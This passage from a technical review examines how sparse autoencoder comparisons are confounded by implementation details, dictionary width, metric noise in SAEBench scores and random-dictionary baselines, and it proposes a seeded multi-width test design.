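Baker and Li measured how large such differences can be by comparing two implementations of the same objective, a TopK SAE with a penalty on large latent values. They trained each with 13 random seeds. After they matched three settings, the implementations still differed in how they drew the initial weights and in one adjustment to the decoder's gradients. One implementation explained 82.8% of the variance and the other 84.6%. Matching those two details as well removed any measurable difference.

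That gap of 1.8 points is about as large as the reconstruction gap Bussmann and colleagues found at 65k between Matryoshka (70%) and BatchTopK (72%). The effect won't be the same everywhere, since the gradient adjustment made no measurable difference in a TopK SAE without the penalty. Still, a researcher who trains a new design with their own code and downloads the baseline can't tell an improvement of this size from a difference in code. The OthelloGPT comparison has a related problem, because the five downloaded SAEs were trained on raw activations and the three new ones on rescaled activations.

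Scores from different papers are even harder to combine. On the same layer of Gemma-2-2B, Zhu and colleagues' TopK baseline has a TPP of 0.29 with about 37k latents and an L0 of 230. Ghosh and colleagues' BatchTopK SAEs score 0.087 at 16k and 0.060 at 65k, with an L0 of 160. Width can't explain this gap, because the baseline's width is between the other two and its score is more than three times either of theirs. Its higher L0 probably accounts for some of the gap, and the evaluation settings may differ too. Retraining the baseline with the same code, or at least rescoring it, avoids the problem.

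### Why most papers use one width, and the case for doing so

SAEBench's guide calls for a sweep of L0 but not of width, so a researcher can follow it exactly and still publish a ranking at only one width. Karvonen and colleagues recommend the L0 sweep partly because a win at several settings is less likely to be noise, which is equally true of a win at several widths.

Compute time is the other likely reason. Cao and colleagues trained a 24k Tree SAE on GPT-2 small in under three GPU-hours on an A100, but comparing two architectures at six L0 values requires 12 SAEs at one width and 36 at three. Karvonen and colleagues designed the evaluations to take no more than one to two hours per SAE, so scoring alone could grow from 12–24 hours to 36–72.

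The computation needed to train an SAE grows in proportion to its width. Adding 65k SAEs to a study at 16k therefore multiplies the SAE training computation by five, while adding 4k SAEs increases it by only a quarter. The added computation is a good explanation for why a paper has no results at 65k, but a weak one for why a paper with results at 16k or 65k has none at 4k.

There is still a reasonable case for one fixed width. If every paper used the same one, readers could compare new designs directly, and nobody could pick the width that most favored their design after seeing the results. The money saved could pay for repeated runs. Baker and Li trained most of their settings with 13 seeds at a single width, which shows how much the scores vary by chance. When the difference between two designs is small, repeated runs at one width can be more informative than one run at each of three widths.

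A fixed width makes results comparable across papers only if researchers agree on it, and in this sample they don't. Wang and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues, and Martin-Linares and Ling all trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, but with 16k, 37k and 65k latents. SAEBench's three widths are the obvious candidates for a standard because each already has baselines.

A paper with its main results at 16k could also compare the new design with its strongest baseline at 4k, using two L0 values. Training those four SAEs would take about as much compute as training one more 16k SAE. The comparison would show whether the new design still leads in a narrow dictionary, but not what happens at 65k.

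## Audits: how large a gap must be before it counts

Scoring two architectures at a second width only helps if the change between widths is larger than the noise in the scores. Chanin measured that noise in May 2026 for six SAEBench evaluations: default sparse probing, a newer probing variant with 113 datasets, SCR, TPP, automated interpretability and RAVEL. We can use these measurements to judge claims about width, although the audit wasn't about width.

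### The same SAE scored five times

Chanin ran each evaluation five times on one Gemma Scope SAE with 65k latents, changing only the random seed, so any difference between runs is measurement noise.

Suppose someone scores two SAEs once each. If one score has variance $\sigma^2$, the difference between the two has variance $2\sigma^2$. Five runs give only a rough estimate $s$ of $\sigma$, so Chanin uses a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom. The smallest gap that is reliable at the 95% level is

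$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,4} \cdot s\sqrt{2} = 2.776 \times 1.414\,s \approx 3.93\,s$$

| Score | Mean | Spread (s) | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113-dataset probing, k = 1 | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Default probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 20 latents | 0.263 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Default probing, k = 1 | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
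| TPP, 20 latents | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.063 |

The SCR and TPP thresholds here come from applying his formula to the 20-latent setting. For TPP, the smallest reliable gap is larger than the score.

These thresholds are rules of thumb, because the spread differs between SAEs. For RAVEL, the spread is 0.003 on the 16k Gemma Scope SAE, which triples the threshold to 0.012.

Averaging several runs per SAE lowers the threshold, though by less than Chanin's audit suggests. His shortcut thresholds are about 1.6s for three runs and 1.0s for five, but his formula gives about 2.3s and 1.5s.

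He also reseeded the 16k SAE from the same layer, which gives a direct comparison of two widths. Default probing at k = 1 averages 0.756 at 16k and 0.722 at 65k, a gap far outside the noise with five runs each. But on the 113 datasets both SAEs score 0.763. The two SAEs may differ in L0, but that can't explain why the gap appears in one probing test and not the other. The choice of datasets is the more likely reason. Kantamneni and colleagues, whose tasks the 113-dataset variant uses, also found that width mattered little on average. So the drop in default probing at 65k may be due more to a handful of datasets than to a general effect of wide dictionaries.

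### Scores during training

A useful score should also distinguish between different SAEs and improve as an SAE trains. To check this, Chanin trained two groups of SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and scored them repeatedly during training.

The first group has four very different SAEs, BatchTopK and Matryoshka at L0 targets of 50 and 100, each trained on 1.5 billion tokens. For every score, he divided the variation between the SAEs by the jitter between successive checkpoints. A ratio of 1 means the two are equal, and he treats 2 or more as comfortable. The ratio reaches 14 for reconstruction error, 5 to 7 for the 113-dataset probe, about 4 for default probing at k = 1, and 1.8 for automated interpretability.

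SCR and TPP can fall as training continues, which is a worse problem. TPP with 50 or more latents fell for all four SAEs, and SCR with 20 latents fell by about 0.07 per billion tokens for both BatchTopK SAEs. In one series from Ghosh and colleagues, SCR fell more sharply, from 0.229 after 5 million tokens to −0.061 after 500 million, although L0 also dropped, from 352 to 268.

A score that falls during training seems to be weaker evidence of a faulty metric than Chanin takes it to be. Absorption also gets worse during training, and nobody concludes that the absorption score is broken. If an SAE keeps splitting general concepts as it trains, its score on a test that ablates a fixed number of latents ought to fall. The synthetic results are stronger evidence against the two scores.

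The second group is closer to what researchers usually compare. It has four variants of the Matryoshka SAE that differ only in how many inner levels each training step uses. Chanin trained every variant from three random seeds, for 12 SAEs in total, and split the variation in each of 34 scores into a part due to the variant, a part due to the training seed and a part due to the checkpoint:

| Score | Variant | Training seed | Checkpoint |
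|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| 113-dataset probing, k = 1 | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| RAVEL | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| SCR, 20 latents | 15% | 68% | 17% |
| TPP, 20 latents | 5% | 15% | 80% |
| Default probing, k = 1 | 5% | 71% | 24% |

By chance alone, the variant's share would exceed 20% less than once in a thousand tries. It exceeds 20% for only seven of the 34 scores: four measures of reconstruction or live latents, the 113-dataset probe at k = 1 and k = 5, and RAVEL.

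On nine of the 34 scores, including default probing at k = 1 and SCR and TPP with ten latents, a different variant scored best under each of the three seeds. Someone who trained each variant once would have reported a winner determined largely by the seed. As Chanin acknowledges, this count is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the winner under each seed were drawn at random from the four variants, all three winners would differ 3/8 of the time, or on about 13 scores, which is more than the nine observed. The evidence for the seed's influence comes mainly from the variance shares.

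### Scores against known features

Because a stable score can still measure the wrong thing, Chanin built versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP for *SynthSAEBench*, where the true features are known, and scored 35 SAEs (five architectures at seven L0 values). He compared each score's ranking of the SAEs with their ranking by how closely their directions match the true ones, using a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

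| Test, on features the SAE should have learned | Few latents | 100 latents | 500 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | +0.65 (10 latents) | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP | −0.03 (10 latents) | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| Sparse probing, single features | +0.70 (1 latent) | not tested | not tested |

Sparse probing scores track the ground truth reasonably well, but they saturate. With 16 latents, almost every SAE scores above 0.99 on single features, even though the SAEs' match to the true directions varies from 0.56 to 0.79.

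SCR fails a more basic check, because 11 of the 35 trained SAEs in Chanin's comparison scored higher at ten latents than a perfect dictionary made from the true features. This is likely because SCR ablates a fixed number of latents. A concept takes up one or two latents in a perfect dictionary, so ablating ten also removes several unrelated ones.

TPP correlates better with quality when the test uses features that the SAEs are too narrow to represent (+0.42 with ten latents) than when it uses features they should have learned. Width determines which features lack a latent, so TPP could measure somewhat different things at widths of 4k and 65k.

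Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. Noise alone justifies this for TPP with a small number of latents. The case against SCR depends more on the synthetic data. SCR's correlation with quality ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 when he changed how often or how strongly the synthetic features fire, but each variation had only five trained SAEs.

### From a gap to a reversal

Claiming that a ranking changes with width means comparing two gaps, which takes four scores:

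$$D = [S(A,n_1) - S(B,n_1)] - [S(A,n_2) - S(B,n_2)]$$

If the four scores are independent and have the same variance $\sigma^2$, then $D$ has variance $4\sigma^2$ and a standard deviation of $2\sigma$. With Chanin's multiplier, the smallest reliable change is

$$|D|^* = t_{0.025,4} \cdot 2s = 2.776 \times 2s \approx 5.6\,s$$

That is 0.050 for default probing at k = 1 and 0.006 for the 113-dataset variant.

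The calculation assumes one run per SAE, roughly normal noise, and the same spread for both architectures at both widths. Equal spread is doubtful, because default probing has a spread of 0.004 on the 16k SAE and 0.009 on the 65k one. Using each width's own value lowers the threshold to about 0.04. The calculation also assumes that the noise is independent across SAEs, which may be too strict. If all four SAEs are tested on the same texts with the same random choices, part of the noise should cancel.

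A change in the gap that passes this threshold is reliable, but it counts as a reversal only if the gaps at the two widths also have opposite signs and each passes the single-width threshold. On default probing, for example, gaps of −0.03 and +0.03 differ by a reliable 0.06, but neither is larger in size than the single-width threshold of 0.035, so it isn't clear which design leads at either width.

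The same test can be applied to Matryoshka's lead over BatchTopK in Ghosh and colleagues' sweep. The table gives the change in that lead from 16k to 65k latents:

| Score | Change at L0 80 | Change at L0 160 | Smallest reliable change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default probing, k = 1 | +0.010 | −0.049 | 0.050 |
| SCR, 20 latents | +0.067 | +0.036 | 0.044 |
| TPP, 20 latents | −0.019 | −0.026 | 0.089 |
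| RAVEL | +0.036 | +0.014 | 0.006 to 0.017 |

The changes on probing and TPP could all be noise, but one of the two SCR changes is too large to be. Of these scores, RAVEL is the only one on which the order reversed. At an L0 of 80, that reversal just passes every threshold, including the one for each width.

The seven flips between BatchTopK and JumpReLU seem mostly due to chance, since two equally good designs with noisy scores would flip in about eight of 16 comparisons.

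### Noise from training

The thresholds so far treat each SAE as fixed. A claim about an architecture has to hold for other SAEs trained the same way, so its threshold must also account for noise from the training seed.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), the BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B have a spread across three seeds of 0.026 on default probing at k = 1 and 0.049 on RAVEL. These spreads are about three and fifty times the reseeding noise of Chanin's 65k SAE, respectively. Three seeds give a rough estimate of the spread, and on layer 19 the RAVEL spread is only 0.011. Treating the layer 12 figures as exact lowers the multiplier from 5.6 to 3.9. Even then, the smallest reliable change is 0.10 for probing and 0.19 for RAVEL, so the RAVEL reversal is not reliable.

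### What the audit leaves open

Chanin reasonably excluded absorption because it diagnoses one specific failure and isn't meant as a general measure of quality. As a result, the score with the clearest width effect has no noise threshold, but we can calculate how large its spread would have to be to explain a given change. At an L0 of 80, Matryoshka's absorption lead grew by 0.144 between 16k and 65k latents. That would be noise only if a single absorption score had a spread of at least 0.026, about as large as the spread of default probing across training seeds. At an L0 of 160, the lead grew by 0.060, and a spread of 0.011 would be enough. The change at an L0 of 80 is probably real, but the change at 160 is uncertain until someone measures absorption across seeds.

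The audit also covers few widths. Both groups of trained SAEs have 32,768 latents, and every synthetic SAE has 4,096. Only the reseeding test includes two widths on the same layer. A score could still track quality well at 4k latents and badly at 65k, which is quite plausible for SCR and TPP because their budgets are fixed.

### Can a random dictionary earn the score?

Noise is one reason to distrust a score. Another is that a large dictionary might score well without having learned much. Korznikov and colleagues tested three kinds of partly random SAE:

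- In the frozen decoder, every latent writes a random direction that never changes, and only the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- In the frozen encoder, random weights determine what each latent responds to, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

They made every dictionary 32 times as long as the activation vector, which gives 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 on Llama-3-8B. These are the BatchTopK results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 160:

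| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, k = 1 | Probing, k = 5 | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

According to the paper's abstract, the baselines "match" trained SAEs, with 0.69 against 0.72 on probing and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. But the 0.69 belongs to the frozen decoder and the 0.73 to the soft-frozen one, and neither does well on both. In the paper's significance tests, the trained SAE won 21 of 30 comparisons on probing at k = 1 and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. The tests used three seeds, so finding no difference in the other comparisons is weak evidence that none exists. Each baseline also trains at least half of the SAE, so it learns a good deal.

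The study does show that an SAE can get a respectable score with far less learning than one would think. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* similarly reports that SAEs trained on a language model with random weights often got interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs trained on a trained model.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that "dictionary scale alone" can inflate probing scores, because some of tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance. They never varied the width for one language model, so their data can't show this. The closest test is their frozen encoder, which scored 0.638 with 73,728 random latents. Karvonen and colleagues got about the same score (0.65) from the best single entry of the activation vector, which has only 2,304 entries. If having many candidates were enough, the random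 latents should have scored higher than that, although the two studies may differ in other settings.

A rough calculation also suggests that width has only a small effect on chance matches. In 2,304 dimensions, the best of 4,096 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.076 with any given concept, and the best of 65,536 has about 0.090. Sixteen times as many latents therefore improve the best chance match by less than a fifth. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so the calculation is only a guide.

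*SAE-Audit* (2026), which uses SAE latents to predict features of clinical trials, provides somewhat more direct evidence. When predicting how many participants a trial had, the SAE's average error was 15.7 participants lower than that of 107 random directions but no lower than that of 408, so the number of directions mattered. However, the probe probably used all the directions together, so a larger set gave it more information, whereas a k = 1 probe uses only one latent however large the dictionary is.

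Dictionary size probably accounts for a small part of the probing score, but nobody has measured how much. Training frozen encoders with dictionary sizes of 4k, 16k and 65k at the same L0 would show the size of the effect.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on synthetic data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. When some features fired much more often than others, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9% of them, and TopK recovered 43%. That ranking depends on the setting. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of features in 768 dimensions, with all of them equally common. At about 3,000 features, ReLU and TopK SAEs both matched the true directions almost perfectly (0.98). At about 9,000, ReLU scored 0.78 and TopK 0.23. The number of true features grew along with the dictionary, so this isn't a pure width effect, but it shows that a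 synthetic ranking at one size can be misleading.

No one seems to have published a rebuttal of the random-baseline study. On the Hugging Face page for *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, only the researchers' own summary and automated messages appear below the abstract. Chanin cites the study as complementary to his audit. The researchers themselves made the main change. In the first version, they concluded that SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the November 2026 version, they conclude that current metrics can't establish that SAEs do, and add that this is not a verdict against SAEs. The evidence supports the second conclusion much better.

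### A sound test of a width reversal

The nearest existing example is *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026). Its method, BeFOND, has no encoder and works out the active latents for each input step by step. The paper compares BeFOND with other SAEs at widths from 16k to 524k, using the 113-dataset probe and RAVEL, the two quality scores that did best in the audit. BeFOND kept improving with width while the baselines largely levelled off, so its lead grew. The comparison doesn't hold training equal, but the difference should favour the baselines, which include Gemma Scope SAEs trained on 8 billion tokens, far more than BeFOND needed to match them.

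A test designed to detect a reversal could look like this:

| Part | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Architectures | The new design and its strongest baseline, trained with the same code and data | Differences in code can be as large as the gap |
| Widths | 4k, 16k and 65k | Two widths can show a reversal; a third shows whether it is part of a trend |
| L0 | Two values, such as 40 and 160, matched on measured L0 | L0 can change a lead as much as width does |
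| Training seeds | Five for each combination | The seed can matter more than the variant |
| Main score | 113-dataset probing at k = 1 | Low noise, and it separates similar SAEs best |
| Other scores | RAVEL, and absorption with its own reseeding | Theory predicts the largest width effect on absorption |
| Random baselines | A frozen encoder and a frozen decoder at each width | They show how much of the score comes from size |

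The last row has a precedent in *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, which compares every stability score with the score a random dictionary would get.

Researchers should state the threshold before they see the results. With $S$ training seeds for each of the four kinds of SAE, and $s$ now the spread across those seeds, the smallest reliable change in the gap is

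$$|D|^* = t_{0.025,\,4S-4} \cdot \frac{2s}{\sqrt{S}}$$

The smallest detectable change is about 2.7 times the training spread, s, with three seeds and 1.9s with five. With a training spread of 0.026, five seeds can detect a change of 0.049 on default probing, so an audit using that score would still miss most of the changes in published sweeps. To count as a reversal, each design should also lead by at least 1.5s at one of the two widths, and the order should flip at both L0 values. Choosing one main score in advance also matters, because testing five scores on three pairs of widths makes 15 tests. If those tests were independent, noise alone would produce at least one false positive in about half of studies at the 95% level.

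Two architectures, three widths, two L0 values and five seeds make 60 SAEs, not counting the random baselines. Chanin's 32k SAEs took four to five hours per 500 million tokens on one H100. If training time grows in proportion to width, the 60 SAEs would take about 210 to 260 hours, less than half the time he spent scoring his checkpoints. A smaller group could drop the 16k SAEs and still test for a reversal, but this would save little because the 65k SAEs account for about three quarters of the compute.
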